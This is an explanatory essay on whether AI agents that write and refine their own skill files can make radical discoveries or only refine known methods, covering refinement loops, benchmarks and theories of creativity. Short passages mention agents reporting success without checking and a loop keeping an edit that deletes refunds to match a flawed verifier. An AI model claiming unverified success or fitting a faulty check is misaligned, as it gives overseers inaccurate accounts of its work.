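# Can skills written by AI agents produce radical discoveries, or only refine known principles?

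## What an agent skill is and how agents write their own

AI agents can now write and improve their own skills, which are files of instructions and scripts that a language model uses to do a particular kind of task. One view is that this improves performance by making better use of principles people already know, but rarely produces a large intuitive leap. On this view, people will still be the ones who make radical discoveries, meaning results that rest on a principle nobody had as an option before.

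### Agents, base models and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it cannot open a file or check whether a program it has written runs. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps, using tools such as a code runner or a web browser. Suppose someone asks an agent which product sold best last year. The agent lists the files in a folder, opens one, writes a short program to add up the sales, runs it, gets an error, corrects the program and continues until it has an answer or reaches a limit. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, applies the term "agent" to a model running in a loop with tools and memory, but not to the same model called only once.

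The base model is the trained network inside the agent. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The weights stay fixed while the agent's skills change. The harness is all the software around the base model. It runs the model, gives it tools, stores its notes and stops it when the job is done.

An agent's performance depends a good deal on its harness. An agent may report success without checking that the required file exists, or keep retrying a failing command, and a rule in the harness can prevent both. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the pass rate of the model MiniMax M2.5 on one set of command-line tasks from 40.5% to 61.9% by changing only the harness. Their procedure used scores on those same tasks to choose among changes, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

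### What a skill contains

A skill is a part of the harness that is easy to inspect because most of it is ordinary prose. The current format first appeared in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard, so that a skill written for one company's agent could work in another's. The next day, in *Agent Skills* (Willison, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison said he thought the standard could be read in a few minutes and left a lot unspecified.

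Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, a skill is a folder with one compulsory file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which covers what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in whatever form the writer likes. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. An invented skill for cleaning spreadsheets could be as small as this:

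```
---
name: clean-sales-sheet
description: Cleans exported sales spreadsheets. Use when
  someone asks to tidy or deduplicate a sales file.
---
1. Remove duplicate rows.
2. Write every date as year-month-day.
3. Save the result as a new file. Leave the original alone.
```

A model can take in only so much text at once, and the full instructions for a hundred skills would use up that space. So the harness first shows the model only the name and description of each skill, which together take about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a description seems to fit the task, the agent opens the full SKILL.md, which the standard's maintainers recommend keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the skill's other files only when it needs them.

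Anthropic gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. The main file points to a second file on filling in forms, which the agent reads only if it has a form to fill in. The folder also contains a Python script that lists the fields in a form. The agent can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF. The script also gives the same answer every time, while a model reading the PDF may not.

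A skill with excellent instructions may therefore never be used if its description is vague. The specification's example of a poor description is "Helps with PDFs." A person or agent improving a skill has to get the description right as well as the instructions.

People wrote most of the early skills by hand. Anthropic's engineers compared writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. They also advised users to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill, and hoped that agents would eventually "create, edit, and evaluate Skills on their own". A skill written by a model is called self-written, as opposed to expert-written.

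### Voyager, the first skill library

Agents wrote their own skills before the SKILL.md format existed. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays Minecraft, a game in which the player digs up materials and crafts them into better tools. The base model, GPT-4, proposed each new task based on what the agent was carrying and what was nearby, then wrote a short program to carry it out. If the program failed, GPT-4 received the error message or feedback from the game, for instance that it needed two more planks to make sticks, and tried again. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the agent had completed the task. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

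When a program worked, the agent stored it in a library, indexed by a description of what it did. For each later task, the harness added the five most relevant programs to GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 could write new programs that called them. The agent accumulated skills this way without any change to GPT-4's weights.

Wang and colleagues also ran the agent without its library, with mixed results. Wooden, stone and iron tools took 7, 9 and 29 rounds of prompting without the library, and 6, 11 and 21 with it. Only the agent with the library made a diamond tool, but it did so in one run out of three, which is weak evidence. The library helped more clearly when the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks. It then needed 18 to 21 rounds on average, against 26 to 36 without stored skills. The stored programs also helped AutoGPT, a different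 agent that had not written them. It failed all twelve attempts at these tasks without the library and succeeded in four of twelve with it.

Wang and colleagues say the agent makes "novel discoveries". The items were new to the agent, but Minecraft's designers had put all of them into the game, along with the rules for making them.

### How the refinement loop works

Agents today write skills in two settings. The first is during a job. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent that lacks a suitable skill writes a SKILL.md file, adds scripts and sometimes tests for them, and can use the new skill only once those tests pass. The tests catch a lot of broken code, but they are a weaker check on whether the skill does the right thing, because a model that has misunderstood the task can write the same misunderstanding into the tests.

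Most of the research on self-improving skills concerns the other setting, a separate period of practice. Skill refinement is an automated loop that edits a skill, tests it and keeps the edits that score better. It needs tasks and a verifier, which scores each attempt. A verifier can be a test suite, a benchmark with known answers, a program that checks mathematical proofs, or another language model acting as a judge. Chen and colleagues use the word only for checkers guaranteed to be sound. Someone first divides the tasks into a practice set and a held-out set. Then the loop runs roughly as follows.

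1. The agent attempts a batch of practice tasks with the current skill.
2. The harness records a trace of each attempt: the messages, the tool calls, what came back, and the verifier's score.
3. A model reads the traces of the failures and looks for a cause that several of them share. The final error is a poor guide to this. Two attempts can both run out of time, one because the agent repeated a broken command and the other because it never stopped exploring, and they need different fixes.
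4. The model proposes an edit to the skill, usually a small one. A complete rewrite can wipe out instructions that were working.
5. The agent attempts the held-out tasks with the edited skill. The model that proposed the edit has not seen traces from these tasks, so an edit that only patches particular practice tasks should gain nothing.
6. If the held-out score has gone up, the edited skill replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays, and a note of the failed edit goes into a log so that the model does not propose it again. The loop returns to the first step.

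Published methods vary these steps. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) accepts an edit only if the held-out score rises, while Zhang and colleagues also accept one that leaves the held-out score unchanged and raises the practice score. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) keeps several good versions at once and lets a new one replace the weakest. The choice of model for the third and fourth steps probably matters more for discovery. Zhang and colleagues have the agent's own base model diagnose and edit. *SkillOpt* uses a separate frontier model, so the skill may contain things that the agent using it could not have worked out.

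### Two rounds with a spreadsheet skill

For the invented skill above, suppose a company has 60 exported sales files, each of which a bookkeeper has cleaned by hand. The verifier is a script that compares the agent's version of a file with the bookkeeper's, cell by cell, and passes it only if they match. Forty files are for practice and 20 are held out. With the skill's three original instructions, the agent's versions of 22 practice files and 11 held-out files pass.

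In the first round the model reads the 18 failed traces and finds that ten involve dates. These files came from the London office, which writes the day first, and the agent turned 3 April into 4 March. The model proposes a new instruction to check, before converting any dates, whether the first number in the column ever goes above 12 and, if so, to treat the whole column as day-first. It also adds a short script for this check. With the edited skill the agent passes 15 of the 20 held-out files, and the loop keeps the edit.

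The second round starts from the improved skill, and the agent passes 31 practice files. Five of the nine remaining failures involve duplicate rows that the agent missed because one copy had a stray space or a capital letter in the customer's name. The model proposes deleting any row whose customer, date and amount match an earlier row, ignoring spaces and capitals. This edit fixes one held-out file but breaks three others, because some customers had bought the same thing twice in a day, under different order numbers. The score drops from 15 to 13, so the loop rejects the edit and records the result in the log, which gives the model a reason to look at order numbers next time.

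In real runs, though, an agent can pass a file on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed, so a rise from 15 to 16 would be weak evidence that the edit helped. Ren (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested seven refinement methods on six models and found that the proposals included helpful edits, but that the selection step was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones, so mistakes built up over the rounds. The held-out sets can also be very small. In one experiment, Alzubi and colleagues selected skills on 17 questions, so a single question moved the score by almost six percentage points. A larger held-out set or repeated attempts would reduce the problem but take more computation, because the agent has to run through all the tasks again for every candidate edit.

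The loop keeps whichever edits happen to do well on the held-out tasks, so after enough rounds of reusing those tasks, the score on them is too high. Yang and colleagues therefore set aside a third group of tasks, which they use only for the final result.

### What the loop can change and what it cannot

Zhang and colleagues give a compact notation for this. Let *M* be the base model, *h* the harness, which includes any skills, and *x* a task. Running *M* under *h* on *x* produces a trace *τ* and an output *y*, and an evaluator *E*, the verifier, turns (*x*, *τ*, *y*) into a result such as pass or fail. Refinement produces a series of harnesses *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, while *M* and *E* stay the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore infer that any change in the results must come from the harness. This holds for averages over many runs, but given Ren's findings, luck could considerably affect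 the result of a single run.

Skill refinement changes only one part of *h*, the skill, which includes its description, instructions, scripts and reference files. A script can do arithmetic that the model would get wrong, and an instruction can make the agent check its work every time instead of occasionally. But the base model stays the same, however many rounds the loop runs. If the model cannot follow an instruction, the loop can only try a different wording or use a script for the task.

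The goal is also set outside the loop. In the spreadsheet example, somebody decided that sales files needed cleaning and picked the 60 files. Editing SKILL.md can't turn that task into a study of why sales fell in March.

The loop also cannot correct its verifier. Suppose the bookkeeper had left out refunds by mistake. An agent that kept the refunds would fail the comparison, and the model would eventually propose an instruction to delete them. That edit would raise the score, so the loop would keep it.

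Chen and colleagues use the term "bounded self-refinement" for improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator, and nearly all of the papers they surveyed study it. They contrast it with open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system also changes the criteria or the machinery by which it improves. A few experimental systems move in that direction by training a model's weights so that it writes better skills, or by letting the evaluator evolve along with the agent. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, Weng (2026) counts both a model that rewrites its own weights and a model that improves its successor's training pipeline as recursive self-improvement. An agent that edits a SKILL.md file changes neither its weights nor its successor's training pipeline.

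## What counts as a radical discovery, and why refinement is said to miss it

The spreadsheet skill got better at a job people already knew how to do. To claim that self-written skills rarely do more than this, we need a way to tell a new idea from a better version of an old one. This is hard because almost every improvement has something new in it. We can start with the set of choices that was open to whoever designed the method.

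### A space of design choices

In 1900 a clockmaker had to choose a source of power, such as a falling weight or a coiled spring, and a part that moves at a steady rate, such as a pendulum or a balance wheel. Some options also required setting a number, like the length of the pendulum. These choices make up a design space, and each clock of the period is a point in it.

Refinement improves a method while keeping its principle. A clockmaker who slightly shortens the pendulum of a slow clock is refining it. Recombination joins known components or ideas in a new arrangement, as when someone first drove a pendulum with a spring instead of a weight. A radical discovery rests on a principle or concept that was not among the earlier options. In 1927 engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories built a clock that kept time by the vibrations of a quartz crystal in an electric circuit, which nobody could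 have arrived at by adjusting pendulums.

A method can be described by its options *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ, one from each of the sets *O*₁, …, *O*ₖ, and a list of numbers *θ*. Refinement changes *θ*. Recombination picks a different combination of options from the same sets. A radical discovery adds an option to one of the sets, or adds or removes a whole set. Even five sets of four options give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations before anyone adjusts a number, so a search can keep finding unfamiliar designs for a long time without changing the sets.

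Whether a discovery counts as radical depends on how broadly the space is defined, though. Radio engineers were already using quartz crystals to keep transmitters on frequency before 1927. Quartz was a new option for clockmakers, but in a space that covers all electrical equipment, the quartz clock is a recombination. A critic could deny that anything is radical by widening the space to include every idea ever published, or argue the opposite by narrowing it. It is probably fairest to define the space before looking at the result, using the methods that people in the field had tried or discussed by that date. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares agents' methods with human ones in spaces of roughly this sort.

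The definition is about the result, and an intuitive leap may not be the only way to reach it. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman discuss Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967 noticed a regular signal on the chart recorder of a new radio telescope. She was a second-year PhD student, took the signal for "scruff" and could not explain it, yet she discovered the pulsar. Duede and Friedman conclude that a discoverer does not need deep competence in the field, and that AI systems can make discoveries too. Philosophers disagree about that, but a definition by results does not require settling the dispute or deciding whether a language model has intuitions.

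### Boden's three kinds of creativity and Kuhn's revolutions

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divides creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new ideas within an accepted style of thinking, which she calls a conceptual space. Transformational creativity alters or drops one of the rules that define the space. In her example, chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring. Chemists then spent many years exploring the ring compounds that his idea made possible.

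Transformational creativity is close to radical discovery as defined above, recombination is close to combinational creativity, and refinement is a cautious form of exploration. The match isn't exact. Harvey's idea of the heart as a pump is combinational in Boden's terms, but if no anatomist of his day had machines on the list of options, it was also a new option for anatomy. Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A radical discovery has to be new in history, whereas the items that the Minecraft agent Voyager "discovered" were new only to Voyager.

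Boden admits that exploration and transformation have no sharp boundary. Even a trivial rule change allows something the old rules did not, so a strict reading would count every tweak as a transformation. She suggests counting superficial changes as exploration, and accepts that someone must then judge which changes are superficial.

In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest of the three for computers, because picking out the interesting combinations takes a huge store of everyday knowledge. Language models have such a store. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) asked 35 models and 75 people to find links between unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and to invent new concepts from them. Nearly every model outscored the people on each task, so recombination is not unique to people. The models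 had most trouble when they had to find an abstraction that covered both things, and one in five of the concepts they invented for a given item reused properties that another model had also proposed.

The best-known account of radical change in science is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science, using their field's shared theories, methods and standards to solve puzzles. Sometimes results that don't fit pile up until people lose confidence in the shared framework, or paradigm, and a scientific revolution replaces it. Most refinement, recombination and exploration belong to normal science. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Kuhn's terms to sort current research agents into those that help with puzzle-solving, with judging anomalies and with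 "paradigm-shift exploration". The last label describes the kind of work a system supports, so it can apply to a system that has never shifted a paradigm.

*Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) combines Boden's scheme with Kuhn's to produce a rough measure of radicalness. It represents a field as a network in which each rule points to the rules it presupposes. A rule's transformative potential is the number of other rules that depend on it, directly or through a chain. The paper proves that the rule with the greatest potential is always an axiom, meaning a rule that presupposes no others. Anything that depends on a rule also depends on whatever that rule presupposes, so the count grows with each step toward the axioms. This result follows almost directly from how the network is defined, and the counts vary with how finely someone divides a field into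 rules. But the measure makes radicalness a matter of degree, which fits Boden's admission that there is no sharp line.

### Radical, difficult, surprising and important

A radical discovery goes against a field's assumptions, though people often use the word for results that are merely hard to get. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, essentially solved a fifty-year-old problem. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) reports that over three million scientists have used AlphaFold's database. The work was difficult and important, but biologists had already stated its goal and could already measure it. By contrast, Ignaz Semmelweis's advice that doctors wash their hands to prevent childbed fever was easy to carry out, but it went against the field's assumptions, and doctors reviled him for it.

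An idea can become important long after it is proposed, or never. Non-Euclidean geometry dropped one of Euclid's axioms in the early nineteenth century and had little use outside mathematics until Einstein needed curved space for his theory of gravity. Surprise is the least reliable of the three signs because it depends on what the observer expected.

### Four test cases

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol after playing a move, move 37, that hardly any professional would have considered. Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, takes moves like this as proof that AI could "transcend human intuition". Perhaps it was, but the rules of Go had always allowed the move, so AlphaGo was exploring within the space of legal play. It is less certain whether the move also fell within accepted strategy. Professionals knew this type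 of move, a shoulder hit, but normally played it nearer the edge of the board, because playing it so far in seemed to give the opponent too much territory. One can say that AlphaGo only changed the distance from the edge, or that it broke a rule of strategy. The first reading seems better, since players could describe the move afterwards with the concepts they already had.

**Forty-eight multiplications.** Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the way taught at school takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels brings the 4-by-4 case down to 7 × 7 = 49. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and a verifier scores them, found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Methods of this family all have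 the same form. If *a*₁, …, *a*₁₆ and *b*₁, …, *b*₁₆ are the entries of the two matrices, the method computes *R* products

*m*ᵣ = (*u*ᵣ₁*a*₁ + … + *u*ᵣ₁₆*a*₁₆) × (*v*ᵣ₁*b*₁ + … + *v*ᵣ₁₆*b*₁₆)

and then gets each of the 16 entries of the answer by adding up the products with a third set of coefficients. For *R* = 48 that makes 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 coefficients. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for them until it found a set that worked.

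This counts as refinement under the definition, even though nobody had beaten 49 multiplications in this setting for 56 years. Strassen took the radical step when he saw that multiplying sums of entries could save a multiplication. But the definition works badly for a result that nobody can yet explain. If mathematicians eventually find a structure that explains why 48 is possible, the result may turn out to rest on a concept they lacked.

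In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models. Its central part, attention, computes for each word how much weight to give every other word in the text. Attention and most of the other parts already existed, so the Transformer is a recombination if judged by its components. But the leading translation networks of the time also had a mechanism that processed sentences word by word, with each step depending on the previous one. The Transformer dropped that mechanism, and Boden counts dropping a defining rule as a transformation. Both descriptions are accurate, so the definition doesn't clearly classify the Transformer.

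**Special relativity.** This is the clearest case of a radical discovery. Einstein gave up the assumption that time runs at the same rate for everyone, and a great many other rules depended on that assumption. Schapiro and colleagues give momentum as an example. In Newton's physics it is *p* = *mv*. In Einstein's it is

*p* = *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light, and the two agree only when *v* is much smaller than *c*. Yet some recombination went into relativity as well. Physicists already knew the principle that the laws of motion look the same to everyone moving steadily, and their theory of light already contained a fixed speed. Einstein kept both and removed the assumption that made them clash.

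Relativity and the Transformer therefore both keep familiar parts and drop something that earlier work took for granted. But relativity required more changes elsewhere, because giving up absolute time meant rewriting mechanics, while the Transformer's designers trained their network with much the same mathematics as before.

### The argument in premises

With these terms, the case against refinement runs as follows.

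1. A self-written skill draws on the model's prior, which is what the base model would write or try on a topic before it sees any feedback, and on the feedback that the loop supplies.
2. The loop keeps what scores higher now.
3. A radical idea often lies outside the prior, and often scores worse at first than the methods it will later replace.
4. So refinement rarely reaches a radical idea.

The first premise is close to a description of the loop, since a skill's contents have no other source (when a separate model proposes the edits, that model's prior counts too). It doesn't by itself limit a skill to what the model knew. In the spreadsheet example, a failed edit revealed that some customers buy the same thing twice in a day, which the model could not have known beforehand. The premise restricts discovery only if feedback mostly provides facts about the practice tasks and seldom points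 to a new principle.

The second premise describes most published methods well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) identifies "progressive refinement" as their common mechanism. The strict acceptance rule in *SkillOpt* fits the premise exactly, while methods that accept ties or keep several versions fit it slightly less well. A refinement loop also needs something it can score. Yang and colleagues say their method suits tasks with reliable automatic checks, and that open-ended tasks, where success is subjective or expensive to judge, may need stronger evaluation by people or models.

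The best evidence for the third premise is historical. Kuhn points out that Copernicus's theory hardly predicted the positions of the planets any better than Ptolemy's until Kepler, decades later. Lavoisier's oxygen theory could not account for the many new gases that chemists were finding. If hard-headed people had judged new paradigms from the start only on how many problems they solved, Kuhn wrote, "the sciences would experience very few major revolutions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* adds that a new theory may leave unexplained something that the old one explained, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. Suppose that in 1543 a loop had been refining a skill for predicting planetary positions, and somebody had proposed putting the sun in the middle. The edit would have required a complete rewrite and predicted about as well as the old skill, so a rule that accepted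 only clear improvements would have rejected it.

Some new principles are exceptions and succeed at once. The Transformer beat earlier translation networks in its first published tests. General relativity gave the right figure for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for years. Kuhn himself says that French opposition to the wave theory of light collapsed after Fresnel showed that there is a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, though he calls such cases extremely rare. His examples also come from the great upheavals of physics, astronomy and chemistry, and new principles might succeed at once more often in engineering, where a test may take an afternoon. This evidence therefore supports the word "often" in the premise, but not a much stronger one.

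The conclusion says "rarely", and the argument gives no support for "cannot". A skill may contain any text and any program, so nothing about the format rules out a new principle. Let *p* be the chance that one round of the loop proposes a radical idea and *q* the chance that the loop keeps it. If the rounds are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* rounds is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ᴺ.

If *pq* is one in 100,000, a thousand rounds give about a 1% chance of success, while a million give more than 99.9%. But the rounds are not independent, because the same model tends to repeat ideas, so a million rounds may be worth far fewer independent ones. If the verifier always scores the idea below the current skill, *q* is zero and no number of rounds will help. Proving that refinement cannot reach radical ideas therefore requires showing that *p* or *q* is exactly zero, which is much harder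 than showing that both are small.

An agent might also reach a radical solution by using a skill that contains nothing radical. For example, a skill might include the instruction to list the assumptions that all earlier solutions share and try dropping each one, which is advice any research supervisor could give. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) prompts language models in a similar way, with one mode in which the model may change rules or assumptions as long as it respects the fixed requirements of the task. The four premises are about how skills improve, so the larger claim that radical discovery stays with people also requires an argument that agents using the improved skills will not make such discoveries.

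### Who holds versions of the argument

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, relied mainly on the second premise in a talk at the 2026 RAAIS conference. According to the organiser's account, Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), agents working on the same open problems as human experts improve quickly and then stall, while the experts keep improving. The agents are good at refining and recombining known methods. Machine learning has advanced by hill climbing, a search that accepts a change only if it immediately raises the score, and so stops when no such change is left, even if better solutions exist elsewhere. Raileanu, drawing on Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's work on stepping stones, thinks the missing piece is a way to measure novelty and promise, which she calls "the right signal".

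She doesn't think the limit is permanent. Her proposals include rewarding ideas for being novel or interesting, and training agents on large numbers of generated research tasks to make them better at discovery in general. The plateau is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that the lack of conceptual leaps causes it, since agents could also level off for more ordinary reasons, such as filling up their working memory with old attempts. The published account also gives no figures for the two curves.

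Battleday and Gershman (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence for science* that the obstacle arises before any search begins. In what they call the easy problem of science, someone has already specified the inputs, the outputs and the measure of success, and only the optimisation remains, though it may be difficult. The hard problem is coming up with the problem, and they write that great scientists are usually "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

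They illustrate this with STAHLp, a program from the 1980s that "discovered" oxygen. Its programmers gave it two statements. The first, from the old theory, was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. The second was Joseph Priestley's observation that the calx consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together these imply that the calx contains itself, and the program removed the contradiction by adding the gas to the first statement. But most chemists in continental Europe in Priestley's time did not think that air could enter into chemical combinations. Lavoisier had to bring gases into chemistry and weigh them before anyone could write the second statement in that form. By giving the program that statement, the programmers had already added the new option to the design space.

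The same is true of AI Feynman. It recovers Newton's law of gravity from a table of numbers, but someone had already chosen the columns, which include the masses, the positions and the gravitational constant.

Battleday and Gershman's hard problem isn't quite the same as radical discovery. They say a first-year graduate student looking for something to work on faces it too, and most of what graduate students come up with is normal science. In 2024 they judged humans to be the only intelligent system able to solve the hard problem. They also described the AI Scientist, an early research agent, as arguably the first artificial scientist to address it, although it mostly produced ideas by splitting, adding or combining existing components. Their argument still applies directly to skill refinement, because the practice tasks and the verifier come from outside the loop.

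A third version starts from the model's training. In *The Industrialization of Research*, the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot (2026) describes language models as machines that recombine what they learned, and says that relativity required physicists to abandon their framework. He proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 to see whether it finds special relativity. Present models were trained on text about relativity, so the test would need one trained only on older text.

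Jeannot calls the question open and thinks the evidence so far gives little ground for confidence. He also reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply there. That may still be recombination, but if so, recombination can achieve much more than the word suggests. The contrast he draws is also less clear than it looks, because Einstein abandoned one assumption to combine two others.

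None of these three is about skills. The closest argument that does mention them is in the section of *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) on where self-evolving skills stall. It argues that an agent's records of its own attempts contain no fact that the model lacks, so a skill distilled from them can't supply one. This is a version of the first premise, but it concerns facts. A new principle need not contain any new facts, as relativity shows, so extending the claim to principles needs a separate argument. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent refines both its skills and the instructions it follows when refining them. The paper says that because the base model stays fixed, the gains cannot go beyond what a skill folder can express. That limit is real but very loose, since a folder can hold any program.

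### Whether small steps can add up to a new principle

The main logical objection to this argument is that a radical discovery might come from a long series of small improvements rather than one big jump. Boden notes that evolution has produced major transformations of bodily form through many small changes, few if any of which would count as a transformation on their own. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued similarly that new technologies combine existing ones and then become components of later ones, so a simple stock of parts can grow into things its first users could not have imagined. If he is right, most new options come from recombination.

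An automated loop has done something similar on a small scale. Boden describes a University of Sussex team that used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best scorers, to evolve electronic oscillators in real hardware. The result was a primitive radio receiver that picked up and modified a signal from a nearby computer monitor. It depended on accidents such as a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. The discovery was hardly important, but the team had not thought of radio reception as an option or put the principle into the search.

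The usual reply is that small steps add up to a radical discovery only under certain conditions, which most skill refinement doesn't meet. Each step has to be useful when it is taken, and in evolution and technology, what counts as useful keeps changing. Engineers developed the vacuum tube to amplify radio signals, and it later made electronic computers possible. A loop that scored every device on how well it calculated would have discarded it. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak found the same need for useful intermediate steps in a 2006 computer model. Their program started from a single simple logic circuit and combined circuits at random. It built complicated circuits only after it had built simpler ones that were useful in themselves. Evolution also keeps many lineages going at once over a very long time, while a typical skill run edits one file for a limited number of rounds.

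This reply weakens the objection without removing it. It gives reasons why small steps will seldom reach a new principle in a loop with one fixed score, but leaves open what would happen with many scores and a large, varied population of skills.

Human discoveries can also come in small steps. In Battleday and Gershman's account, James Clerk Maxwell reached the idea of the electromagnetic field through a series of mechanical models. He first described magnetism as vortices in a medium, saw that neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, and put small idle wheels between them, as in a gearbox. The wheels turned out to be a good model of electric current. Each change was modest, but Maxwell also kept widening what the model had to explain, from magnetism to currents, and then to static electricity and light. In most skill refinement, the tasks and the verifier stay the same throughout,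 so a person would have to widen the problem in this way.

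## Whether a self-written skill holds anything the model did not already know

According to the first premise, a self-written skill draws only on the model's prior and the feedback from the loop. Researchers can separate the two by withholding the feedback. If a skill that the model writes from its prior alone helps as much as an expert's, the model already knew what the expert knew. If it doesn't help, any gain from a refined skill must come largely from feedback.

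### Skills written before any practice

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on professional tasks, such as finding flood days in river records or comparing a hedge fund's filings. Each task comes with its data, a reference solution and automatic tests. Agents attempt it once without skills and once with skills that experts wrote for that kind of work. In the latest version, which has 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, the skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but lowered it on 13 tasks.

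Li and colleagues also had models write their own skills. In the first version of the benchmark, these skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points. In the latest version, they lowered Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate from 43.0% to 34.9%, GPT-5.5's from 46.8% to 35.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.0% to 24.5%. The expert-written skills raised the same three models' pass rates to between 60% and 67%.

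*You're probably using Agent Skills wrong*, a blog post on the first version, objects that the model had to write its skills before trying the task, and compares this to asking a model to think a little longer before it answers. On this view, a useful skill records what the agent was missing when it got stuck, which nobody knows beforehand.

The wording of the prompt supports the objection. The model had to write one to five skill documents "before attempting to solve this task" and then solve it with their help. In the later version, the model writes the skill in a separate step, under the instruction "Do not solve the task directly". In some runs it could look through the task's files while it wrote, but it never saw a score. *SkillsBench* is therefore weak evidence of what agents can learn from practice, and is more useful here as a measure of what the model already knew. The post's author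 also reran the benchmark with skills written after a struggle with the task and reports that the agents did very well, but gives no figures and says that money ran out before a full check.

The drop of 8 to 11 points is hard to interpret, even as a measure of the model's prior knowledge. Li and colleagues read a sample of twelve runs in the Codex and Gemini harnesses. In ten of them the agent never opened the skill, so its contents cannot have caused the result in those runs. In one Claude Code run, the model had already made a correct 3D file while preparing its skill, but it left the file in a temporary folder, as instructed, and used up the attempt on writing. There is fairly good evidence that such skills bring no gain, but weaker evidence that their contents do harm.

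The 16.6-point figure for expert-written skills is probably too high, because some of it reflects the writers' knowledge of the particular tasks. *SkillsBench Review* points out that contributors wrote the skills together with the tasks. The skill for the hedge fund task includes a script for comparing holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as in the task. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes researchers who say that the three skills for a flood task "almost directly spell out the exact solution guide". In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, even though the right ones were available.

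The flood-risk task also shows that "what the model did not already know" can mean either what is outside its prior (what it writes or tries unprompted) or what is missing from its weights. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of attempts passed. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard method of the US Geological Survey, along with the function calls to use, and 68.5% passed. The method is in hydrology textbooks, so the models had very likely come across it in training, but they didn't use it unprompted. An expert's skill can thus lie outside the prior even if everything in it is already in the weights. A radical discovery would have to be missing from both the prior and the weights.

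### Thirty rewrites without feedback

Even if models write weak skills from nothing, they might still be able to improve good ones. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving six models the expert-written skills from *SkillsBench*. Each model looked for problems in the text and rewrote it to fix them, then did the same to its own output, for thirty successive rounds. The models saw no tasks, runs or scores during the rewriting. Each model then worked as an agent, using the skills it had rewritten.

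The pass rate was 40.2% with the original skills. It was 7.1 points lower after one rewrite, 10.9 lower after five and 14.6 lower after thirty, when it stood at 25.7%. By then every model did worse than with the original skills. Thirty rewrites also lowered accuracy on two sets of questions about logic and medical calculations. Accuracy on the logic questions fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, about the same as with no skill, and on the medical ones from 89.7% to 78.7%, slightly below the 81.1% that the models reached without one. Guo and colleagues ran the whole of *SkillsBench* sixteen times with one of the models, GPT-5.6-Luna, and the rewritten skills did worse than the originals every time, so chance does not explain the drop.

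To find out where the skills were heading, Guo and colleagues sampled each model's prior. They gave the model a one-sentence description of the topic, without the expert's text, and had it write ten skills. Then they measured how far any version *s* of the expert's skill lay from these ten samples *p*₁, …, *p*₁₀:

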